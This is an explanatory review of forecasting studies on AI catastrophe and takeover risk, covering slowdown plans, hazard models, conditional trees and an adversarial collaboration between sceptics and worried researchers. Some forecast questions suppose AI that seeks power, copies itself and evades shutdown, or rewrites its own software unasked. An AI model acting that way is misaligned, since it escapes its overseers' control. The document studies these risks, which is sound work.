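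The 15% is hard to compare with other figures, partly because "total catastrophe" is not a defined outcome like those in the XPT. The interview covers war, extreme concentration of power and the misuse of AI as well as loss of control, and it's unclear how many of these the figure includes. It's also unclear whether the figure assumes only that the two governments sign the deal or also that the deal lasts until 2040, which would make catastrophe less likely.

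The project has explored that difference in role-playing games. In about ten of its roughly 100 games, the United States and China began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these games went much better on average, but a couple still went badly wrong. The games are only weak evidence for a probability estimate, because the player who controls the AIs may decide whether they are aligned.

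One commenter on the project's announcement argued that Plan A's limits on large data centres would fail if researchers found and published a much more efficient way to build AI, because someone could then build a superhuman system on modest hardware. Plan A's openness about research would then help spread the method. Another reader replied that the plan also includes serious efforts to slow research on algorithms. Someone who accepts the first commenter's argument should put the risk under Plan A well above 15%, even if they agree with Kokotajlo about how hard alignment is.

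Another possible slowdown is a complete halt to AI development, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Kokotajlo thinks a halt might be better if it lasted, but expects it to break down sooner, after which companies would race at full speed. A question that assumes "an international slowdown" could therefore refer to two quite different policies, and forecasters who prefer different ones would answer it with different policies in mind.

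A slowdown also delays superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040 in the Plan A scenario. The difference in risk with and without the plan therefore reflects both the later date and the plan's inspections, openness and cooperation between rivals. Separating these effects would require a third forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 only because the technology proves difficult.

Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author of the scenario, had earlier made a broader set of estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranked five situations by how much support efforts to prevent misalignment receive. Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the best case, Plan A, and 75% in the worst, Plan E, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. In Plan D, the second worst, a small team inside an AI company works with limited computing power.

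In Greenblatt's estimates, the odds of takeover are about 40 times as high at 75% as at 7%. The odds implied by LEAP's medians were 5.4 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Greenblatt seems to think that institutional support matters more than the LEAP experts think speed does. But Greenblatt's comparison covers a wider range, from one extreme to the other, and a single author's estimates can be far more extreme than the medians of a varied panel.

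### Where the 75% and 40% come from

Two more figures from the AI Futures Project, a 75% risk at full speed and about 40% under regulation, have since appeared in academic work. Both come from its August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier*, which is about what the United States could do alone, and neither applies to the US–China agreement in Plan A.

The post proposes a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each AI company is creating and the government would set a limit. To stay below it, companies would have to make a convincing case that their systems are safe. The post illustrates the regime with "takeoff", the period from when AI can fully automate coding until it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

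In the illustration, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The regime reduces that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The authors give these numbers "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

They then translate the 40% into an average limit of roughly 1% per company per month, assuming three leading companies. Over 18 months, that gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. But the regime is meant to make takeoff last longer. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6% per company. A monthly limit can therefore allow more total risk when development is slower, unless the government tightens it.

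The 40% is compatible with Kokotajlo's much lower 15% for Plan A. The project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the United States could gain perhaps a year by acting alone. An international agreement could gain many years, which is why the project prefers one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 75% and 40% figures as inputs to a mathematical model of an agreement between two rival countries. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, says the figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. The paper also changes the outcome slightly, from irreversible takeover to catastrophic failure or loss of control.

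The model treats danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan assumes that a 12-month pause, during which safety research continues, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. In the model, this means H falls from 1.39 to 0.51. The year of research must therefore reduce all later hazard to about 36% of its previous level, since 1.39 × 0.36 is 0.50 and the pause itself adds a little risk.

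From these and other assumptions, Gan calculates an 80% chance of catastrophe if the two countries race, 6.7% if both pause for two years and 2.3% if both pause for three. These results follow from the starting numbers and are sensitive to the rest of the model, so they are weaker evidence for a slowdown than they appear. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, with the 75% and 40% unchanged, the risks after two-year and three-year pauses rise to 26.1% and 10.3%.

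The low figures also assume that both countries keep to the agreement. In Gan's main example, cheating becomes easier as computing power grows, and after about 19 months it is no longer in both countries' interest to fund enough monitoring to prevent it. The two-year pause would last longer than that. If the countries also commit to extra safety research and verify each other's work, the agreement can last about 25 months in the model.

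### Safeguards against a known capability

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The institute asked biology and biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

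The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year if AI could not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and at 1.5% if it could. If AI had that ability but synthetic DNA orders were screened and AI models had stronger safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

Unlike the LEAP and Delphi questions, these answers hold both capability and policy fixed. The first comparison changes what AI can do, and the second changes the safeguards but not AI's capabilities. Judging by the medians, the experts thought the capability would make such an epidemic five times as likely and the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

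That is a much larger proportional reduction than the Delphi experts expected for any risk in the table above. The difference may be partly because screening DNA orders blocks a specific route to a weapon, whereas "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" might not include any measure that specific. It may also be because someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs biological material, which gives governments a place to intervene, while a misaligned AI system might have many ways to cause harm.

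The epidemic is smaller than the catastrophes in the other studies. A toll of 100,000 deaths is a tenth of the Delphi study's threshold of 1 million and thousands of times smaller than mass death as LEAP defines it. The study shows how a panel can estimate the effect of safeguards with the capability held fixed, but its results don't carry over to extinction or AI takeover.

### An early attempt in 2023

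Three years before Plan A, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, tried to compare policies directly. They held a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and AI specialists, but on average only five or six people answered each question (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*).

One policy would have restricted how programs could use a language model through its API, its interface with other software. The worry was that early AI agents such as Auto-GPT might repeatedly use a model to improve the code that directed it. The median forecast for this kind of self-improvement was 90% without the restrictions, 67% with them, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of models above a set level of power.

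These policy forecasts are about self-improvement, not catastrophe. An agent could improve its own code and only get slightly better at a harmless task, such as booking flights. But if AI could cause a catastrophe only after improving itself in this way, and the restrictions made no other difference, cutting the chance of self-improvement from 90% to 67% would cut the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter. The workshop didn't address whether either assumption was true.

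Participants' forecasts of catastrophe were not conditional on any policy. The median was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030. Participants also gave an 80% chance of a "moderate" catastrophe by then. A disaster counts as moderate if it leads a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly, so it could be very small.

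Participants also forecast whether the United States would, by 2025, limit the computing power used to train AI. They put the chance at 10% if no moderate catastrophe came first and 30% if one did. They expected a disaster to make strict rules politically possible, so the existence of these limits would be a sign that a disaster had happened.

### What panels have been asked about policy

Leaving aside the policy events inside conditional trees, only the Delphi panel, of those described so far, has given probabilities of catastrophe under a policy condition. It gave them for business as usual and for pragmatic mitigations. The biorisk panel gave probabilities under specific safeguards, but for a smaller disaster. The workshop's conditional questions about API restrictions and open release covered self-improvement but not catastrophe.

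None of these panels estimated the chance of extinction or mass death given an international slowdown, or given no binding regulation of AI developers. The slowdown figures above come from Kokotajlo, from Greenblatt and from Gan's model. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are experienced observers of AI, but both helped write a plan for a slowdown, and neither's estimate shows what a broader group would think.

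LEAP's 2% is the risk given slow progress for any reason, so it may not match the risk under a slowdown that governments agree to. If AI runs into technical limits, companies may go on racing and keeping secrets while their systems improve only gradually. Under a treaty, governments would inspect data centres and share safety research, which could lower the risk. But they could also be holding back systems that companies already know how to build. Progress could then be sudden if the treaty collapsed, whereas a technical limit would still be there. A forecaster could reasonably put the risk under an agreed slowdown above or below 2%.

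A panel question about a slowdown would need to specify at least whether the agreement lasts, how capable AI is when the pause begins, and what happens when it ends. If the wording were as short as the Delphi study's, some experts would imagine a treaty that fails within a year and others a verified pause until 2040.

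## How does a conditional tree work, and what did the AI risk study find?

People who write survey questions about a treaty or an AGI date have already decided that the treaty or date matters. For their conditional trees study, published in August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues instead asked interviewees which future events would most change someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. They then had forecasters estimate how likely some of those events were and how much each would change the risk.

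The superforecasters' estimates of the risk would change most if AI killed more than a million people and the world responded badly. On average, their estimates would not change if machines matched humans before 2040. The experts were far more worried to begin with, and their estimates depended most on whether alignment was succeeding. Only four to eight people in each group answered any one question, so these results are tentative.

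### How a tree works

A conditional tree starts with a forecaster's estimate of the outcome. Two branches lead from it, one for an event happening and one for it not happening. Each branch has a probability and a multiplier, which shows how the estimate changes if that branch occurs. Further events can follow, and the last row gives the estimate at the end of each path.

The researchers illustrate this with made-up numbers about a disease. If the estimated chance that someone is infected starts at 10%, learning that they are vaccinated halves it to 5%. Learning that they have also had contact with the disease then multiplies it by 3.5, to 17.5%.

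A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. McCaslin and colleagues chose the simple version because specialists in AI may know little statistics. Their interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes.

### From 24 interviews to 75 questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then thought of events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. They had to think each event was at least 10% likely. They picked the best one, added detail and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. Most then did the same for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the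 most valuable questions.

On average, the events that experts chose multiplied their estimates by 1.89. Interviewers normally asked for events that would raise the risk, and looked for reassuring ones only sometimes, such as when an interviewee was already very worried. The questions are therefore more about warning signs than about policies that might help.

A team of question writers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most with precise criteria for a yes or no. This sometimes changed the meaning of an idea. One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of life, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question, "administrative disempowerment", omits the inadequate response, and its answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in one country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year.

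Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators ranked the questions as they thought worried experts would. The researchers used these quick judgments to choose 11 questions for a longer survey, including two they picked at random from the low-scoring ones as a check. They also added two popular questions from Metaculus.

This screening was unreliable for questions about events before 2030. The superforecasters' one-minute scores for those questions had almost no correlation with their later, more careful scores. In the quick round, none of them thought fast growth in revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI, would be informative about extinction. In the longer survey, that question ranked second among the 2030 questions. The stand-ins did no better at predicting what real experts would find informative.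 One of the two low-scoring questions chosen at random, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. So the 64 interview questions that never reached the longer survey may include some informative ones.

One of those 64 resembled the international agreement that the earlier panels also never asked about. An interviewee had imagined an AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The question writers turned this into a question about the creation of an intergovernmental body, with the United States and China as members, to set and verify standards for AI development. The question didn't pass the screening, so the study has no careful estimates of how such a body would change the risk.

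### Value of information

In the longer survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts, recommended by the researchers' funder and people in effective altruism, each answered three or six randomly selected questions. For every question, respondents gave the probability of the event, P(c), and the probability of extinction if it happened, P(U|c). They had already estimated the unconditional probability of extinction, P(U), and the survey software checked that the three numbers were compatible.

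The probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen follows from these answers:

P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(U|c) × P(c)] / [1 − P(c)]

To score the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the estimate moves from p to q, the divergence is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

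This is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the estimate moves further. The value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the respondent thinks each answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Take an invented respondent who puts the risk of extinction at 5%. She thinks a certain event has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 12%. By the formula above, the risk must then be 2% if it doesn't happen. The divergence is 0.0377 for the move from 5% to 12% and 0.0121 for the move from 5% to 2%. The value of information is therefore

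0.3 × 0.0377 + 0.7 × 0.0121 = 0.0198

More than 40% of this comes from the case in which the event doesn't happen, so a question about a bad event can be useful largely because a "no" would be reassuring.

The number 0.0198 means little by itself, so the researchers compared each score with the highest one possible. The most informative thing anyone could learn about extinction is whether it will happen. The value of learning that is the entropy of the estimate, a measure of how uncertain the respondent is:

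H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

For an estimate of 5%, this is 0.1985. The question is worth 0.0198/0.1985, or about 10% of the maximum, so she expects the answer to remove about a tenth of her uncertainty about extinction.

The table shows how the score changes if the event becomes unlikely or has little effect on the risk. Her starting estimate is 5% in each row.

| Type of event | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Percentage of maximum |
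|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely, large effect | 30% | 12% | 2% | 10% |
| Unlikely, large effect | 1% | 12% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Fairly likely, small effect | 30% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 0.06% |

The unlikely event would alarm her just as much as the likely one if it happened. But she expects the answer to be "no", and she would learn almost nothing from that, so the question is worth only about a fiftieth as much as the one about the likely event.

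The percentage also makes it easier to compare people who start from very different estimates. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. Someone at 16.8% has about 26 times as much uncertainty, measured by entropy, as someone at 0.25%. Without the percentage, almost any question would look more valuable to the experts than to the superforecasters.

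### Reading a relative risk

The researchers also report each question's relative risk, P(U|c) divided by P(U). A relative risk of 2 means the event would double the respondent's estimate. Unlike the value of information, relative risk doesn't take into account how likely the event is.

Relative risk compares a respondent's estimate if the event happens with their overall estimate, which already allows for the event. It doesn't compare a world with the event to a world without it. The invented respondent's relative risk is 12/5, or 2.4, but she thinks extinction is six times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't.

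An event's relative risk can't exceed 1/P(c), where P(c) is the probability the forecaster gives the event, because the chance that the event and extinction both happen can't exceed the overall chance of extinction. If someone gives an event a 50% chance, learning that it happened can at most double their estimate of extinction risk. A likely event may therefore have a modest relative risk even when the chance of extinction differs greatly between the two branches.

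The study's relative risks are averages of each person's own ratio, so one person with a tiny starting estimate can dominate them. Suppose one forecaster goes from 0.01% to 1% and another stays at 1%. Their ratios are 100 and 1, which average 50.5, but their average estimate only doubles, from about 0.5% to 1%.

### What the two groups answered

The table gives the average answers for nine conditions. The experts didn't rate the two marked "not asked", which the researchers put to the superforecasters in a follow-up survey. "Score" is the percentage of maximum.

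| Condition | Superforecasters: chance / relative risk / score | Experts: chance / relative risk / score |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine parity before 2040 | 53% / 1.0 / 0.14% | 60% / 1.4 / 4.19% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% / 2.5 / 1.68% | 17% / 1.2 / 0.64% |
| AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 39% / 1.0 / 0.26% | 38% / 1.1 / 0.37% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible, judged by 2030 | 39% / 1.9 / 1.37% | 25% / 0.8 / 0.18% |
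| Administrative disempowerment by AI by 2030 | 16% / 13 / 3.55% | 37% / 1.9 / 1.26% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% / 2.4 / 1.59% | 54% / 1.4 / 3.00% |
| AI causes deaths, ineffectual response, by 2050 | 6% / 23 / 6.34% | Not asked |
| High AI investment, low safety indicators, by 2070 | 38% / 1.3 / 0.54% | 19% / 4.2 / 10.19% |
| US limits on computing power before 2050 | Not given / not given / 0.13% | Not asked |

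The order of the scores is weak evidence. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions in either group's main survey. A single strong opinion also produced some of the highest averages, including the superforecasters' score for administrative disempowerment.

The contrast between the groups is a little more credible because it also appeared in another project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate on the subject in April and May 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. In both projects, the less worried participants tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the more worried ones were more likely to value questions about advanced capabilities or alignment. This is only partly a replication, because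 all eight superforecasters had taken part in the debate before they answered the longer survey.

### Does the date or pace of AI progress matter?

The study's closest equivalent to an AGI date is human–machine parity before 2040. A machine achieves parity if it outscores at least two of three graduate students, in physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour exam. The machine and the students can use the internet.

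The superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than not, and their average relative risk was 1.0. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters did give a higher median estimate on the assumption of AGI by 2070, but AGI in that survey had to be able to replace human workers or transform the world as profoundly. A machine could pass a two-hour exam and still do few jobs well. The superforecasters may have thought that exam results are weak evidence of danger.

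The experts' relative risk of 1.4 also looks small partly because they gave parity a 60% chance, which limits the ratio to about 1.7. An expert who held both average views and started at 16.8% would put the risk at about 24% with parity before 2040 and 7% without it. The first figure is about three and a half times the second, not far below the fivefold difference between rapid and slow progress in LEAP. Parity also had the experts' third-highest score. Only four experts answered, so these figures are a poor estimate of what experts in general think.

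Assuming that revenue from deep learning at least doubled every two years until 2030, the superforecasters multiplied their estimates by 2.5 on average, while the experts raised theirs by only about a fifth. Perhaps the experts already expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not revenue grew that quickly.

The experts also expected to learn much more from events after 2030. Their questions for 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. This is one of the study's few statistically significant results, and it doesn't depend on any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were almost the same. If the experts are right, they will learn little about how worried they should be from the events they rated for this decade.

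### Does policy matter?

Only one question in the follow-up survey was about a specific rule. It asked whether the United States would limit computing power before 2050, and it scored 0.13% of the maximum with the superforecasters. Any legal cap on the computing hardware available to a person or company would count, even if only one town adopted it, so a forecaster would learn very little about AI policy from hearing that such a cap existed. The low score therefore doesn't mean the superforecasters thought a strict national limit on AI training would be useless.

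The score also doesn't measure the direction of the change. Some forecasters might expect limits to reduce the danger, while others might take them as a sign that something had gone wrong, as participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop did.

"AI arms race" is a similarly loose condition. It is met if the American and Chinese governments both spend heavily on AI research while their scientists collaborate less and neither economy is far ahead. It is also met, even without a government race, if private investment is very high and no technology company is far ahead of its nearest rival. Neither group changed its estimate much, perhaps because the second case describes ordinary competition.

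The condition "high AI investment, low safety indicators" had the largest effect on experts' estimates, multiplying them by 4.2. Applying that multiplier to their average estimate of 16.8% would give a risk of about 70%. The condition includes political neglect, but it also requires most of a panel of experts to strongly agree, within three years of total worldwide spending on computing for AI reaching $1 trillion, that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful AI systems would be dangerous.

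The panel's view of alignment alone could lead an expert to raise their estimate that far. In addition, Congress counts as neglecting AI safety unless it mentions the subject in some year nearly as often as it mentioned Covid or pandemics in 2021. It could hold many hearings and pass a major law and still count as neglecting the subject. The 4.2 therefore doesn't measure how much the experts thought better policy would help. Only five experts answered, and the eight superforecasters expected a much smaller effect, with an average relative risk of 1.3.

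The superforecasters gave their highest score to "AI causing deaths, ineffectual response". In this scenario, AI systems kill more than a million people within a year without anyone intending it. Two years later, a panel of experts judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. The average superforecaster gave this a 6% chance, and the average relative risk was 23.

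No single person could hold both of those views, because an event with a 6% chance can multiply an estimate by at most about 17. The average of 23 depends on one respondent with a much stronger opinion than the rest. The event also combines a disaster with a failure to respond, so we can't tell from the score which worried the superforecasters more.

How people respond to administrative disempowerment could greatly affect the risk of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenter Will Aldred asked why experts thought such disempowerment would raise that risk, given that such a warning could lead people to take the danger more seriously.

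The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did may not have expected this sort of harm to provoke a useful reaction. In the adversarial collaboration, it had asked about a series of increasingly serious incidents that killed many people or did great damage. The concerned group, which overlapped substantially with the experts in the trees study, said those incidents would lower their estimate of the risk. A disaster could therefore raise or lower these respondents' estimates, depending on whether they expected it to change policy.

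### Were these better questions?

The researchers also tested whether interviews produce more informative questions than forecasting sites do. They compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Among the superforecasters, nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. The interview questions about 2030 were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. For 2050 to 2070 they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

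The comparison favours the interview questions somewhat, because most of them had already passed a screening for high value in which the same superforecasters took part. The popular questions were those that had attracted the most users. People may follow a question about whether a chatbot can beat a chess grandmaster because they enjoy the subject, without expecting to learn anything about extinction. The result is therefore stronger evidence that popularity is a poor guide to value than it is that hour-long interviews are the best way to find good questions.

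### The tree of 16 scenarios

Separate scores don't show how much the estimated risk would change if several events occurred together. The superforecasters would multiply their risk estimates by 2.4 if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and by 1.9 if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible. The combined effect would be the product of the two, about 4.6, only if the second event raised the risk by the same proportion whether or not the first had happened. It should be smaller if both events are mostly evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but it could be larger if a power-seeking AI could use such a pathogen.

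McCaslin and colleagues therefore ran a further survey on four of the superforecasters' top-scoring questions: administrative disempowerment, feasible pathogens, AI-related deaths with an ineffectual response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. The probabilities of the 16 combinations had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed each respondent the overall risk implied by their answers. The survey ran in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May.

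The average answers implied an overall extinction risk of 0.94%. The published tree simplifies the results to two events, the pathogens and the AI-related deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen, in which case the risk would rise to 6.21%, or 6.6 times the overall risk. If neither happened, the risk would fall by about half.

Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives 0.175%, so these forecasters attributed nearly a fifth of the 0.94% total risk to a small set of futures.

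In the full tree, the risk rises to about 10% (10.7 times the starting figure) if all four events happen and falls to about 0.3% (0.3 times the starting figure) if none does. Even if all four happened, the superforecasters would put the risk lower than the average expert in the main survey already did.

The researchers calculated the 10.7 differently from the main survey's relative risk of 23 for the AI-related deaths alone, so the two numbers are not necessarily inconsistent. The 23 is an average of individual ratios, while the 10.7 compares the group's average estimates, so one respondent with a very low starting estimate has less influence on the 10.7.

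The starting figure had also changed since the main survey in July 2023, when the superforecasters' average was 0.25%. By the scenario survey, one respondent had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five had kept their estimates. The second increase alone adds almost half a percentage point to the average of the seven respondents.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for these fourfold increases. Events in the intervening months may have made the two people more worried, or thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds. In the second case, they might have given the higher estimate in 2023 had they thought about the same scenarios then, so a rising p(doom) may not reflect new information about the world.

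The experts didn't take this survey because it would have required too much of their time. The study includes a diagram of their views, but it presents three separate questions side by side, so it can't show how the experts would react to a combination of events.

### The Metaculus series

When the study came out, McCaslin and colleagues invited the public to make the same kinds of forecasts on Metaculus. The series includes the question about extinction, questions about four of the most informative earlier events, and four conditional pairs. In each pair, forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if one of those events happens and if it doesn't.

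By January 2025, 44 forecasters had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024). Their median answer was 1% and their mean was 19.1%, so a minority must have given very high answers. By late October 2025, 76 people had answered, and the community forecast was 2%. That is higher than the superforecasters' average in either survey and far below the experts' 16.8%.

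Metaculus forecasts for the earlier events didn't consistently match either group. In January 2025, 16 forecasters put the chance at 7.9% on *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, about half the superforecasters' average and a fifth of the experts'. But in October 2024, 12 forecasters gave a 70% chance on *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which is about power-seeking AI. That was higher than either group in the study had given.

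The series also separates the disaster from the response, which the original survey had combined. In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), forecasters assume the deaths and estimate the chance that the policy response will be insufficient. The forecast rose from 69% in December 2024, with 22 forecasters, to 80% by late October 2025, with 34.

A matching market, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, put the chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe at 66% if the response was insufficient and 4% if it was adequate. Because both figures assume a catastrophe, the gap between them comes closer to the effect of policy than anything in the original survey. The same market put the chance of extinction at 34% if AI-caused administrative disempowerment happened by 2030 and 8% if it didn't.

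Apparently only two people had traded in that market, so its prices are more like two personal opinions than a crowd forecast. The two traders were also unusually worried, since any overall estimate consistent with 34% and 8% must be at least 8%, which is four times the Metaculus forecast.

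## How much disagreement remains once the conditions are fixed?

Superforecasters and AI experts still gave different forecasts of AI catastrophe after the XPT when both assumed AGI by 2070, so different timelines don't fully explain their disagreement. Two later studies looked for the reasons. In one, people who were worried about AI and people who were not spent eight weeks looking for events that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 1 percentage point of a gap of roughly 20. The other study found that experts disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI will progress.

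### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In this kind of project, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Critics of the XPT had suggested that its two sides failed to converge because they hadn't engaged with each other enough, or because too few participants could make the best case for worrying about AI.

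The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

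The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. In a final survey, each group attributed much the same arguments to the other side as that side gave for itself, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute.

Participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Ord's, which also covers permanent tyranny.

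The median estimate of this risk among concerned participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' estimates still didn't overlap, since the lowest from a concerned participant was 2.4% and the highest from a sceptic was 2%.

Even this small convergence seems to have come more from events in the news than from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public, when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were beginning to react. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now looked more achievable. Another went from 21% to 18%, expecting at least the European Union and the United States to adopt some useful rules.

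Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover somewhat more likely relative to an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

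### What each group forecast when both assumed the same event

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change someone's estimate, nearly all due to be settled by 2030. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They answered in the same format as in the conditional trees study, and the researchers again calculated the risk if the event didn't happen.

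The table gives the median answers for ten events. The first four are about capabilities, and the other six are about regulation or public response. "Muehlhauser policies" are US policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser published through Open Philanthropy. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance / risk if yes / risk if no | Sceptics: chance / risk if yes / risk if no |
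|---|---|---|
| AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 1% / 0.10% |
| Computing power needed for top results in a major AI field falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 32% / 23.1% | 2% / 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% / 30% / 20.7% | 2% / 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car | 20% / 25% / 20% | 5% / 0.20% / 0.12% |
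| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% / 9% / 21.8% | 3% / 0.09% / 0.10% |
| Intergovernmental AI safety body including the US and China | 25% / 17% / 22.2% | 15% / 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Muehlhauser policies | 65% / 20% / 22.9% | 15% / 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI regulation | 36% / 18% / 27.8% | 50% / 0.10% / 0.14% |
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 21% / 21% | 10% / 0.10% / 0.10% |
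| Supporters of one US party are twice as likely to call AI a top priority | 20% / 30% / 16.9% | 20% / 0.12% / 0.12% |

The concerned group and the sceptics still disagree widely when they assume the same event. If governments enforce a pause, the concerned group's median forecast is 9% and the sceptics' is 0.09%, a hundredfold difference. The ratio between the medians is smallest, at about 13, on the question about "escalating warning shots", two separate incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. If both happened, the medians would be 17% and 1.3%.

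Different expectations about policy don't explain the gap either. On four of the five questions about specific rules or agreements, the concerned group expected more action than the sceptics, which should have made it less worried. The groups disagreed most about whether testing would become compulsory, with forecasts of 80% and 10%, but compulsory testing made no difference to either group's median estimate of risk.

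The exception is the AI regulation question, where the sceptics were more hopeful. Using the medians, the concerned group's overall risk estimate is 0.36 × 18% + 0.64 × 27.8%, or about 24%. If the group adopted the sceptics' 50% chance of regulation and changed nothing else, its estimate would be about 23%. Agreeing on whether regulation will come would therefore close only about 1 point of the gap.

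A theoretical solution to alignment would reassure the concerned group more than any policy in the table. If researchers had one that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work, the concerned median would fall to 2%. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.10%, leaving the two groups about 2 percentage points apart. The concerned group would choose the panel of experts who judge whether a solution counts, so the forecasts also depend on how much participants trust that panel.

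These conditional forecasts are fairly unstable. The concerned group's median risk given warning-shot incidents was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. The group's answers may also understate the effect of policy. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers and the public were paying more attention.

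The project also didn't ask about several events happening together, or about policies adopted after 2030. Participants might have agreed more if a question had fixed the whole course of regulation until 2100.

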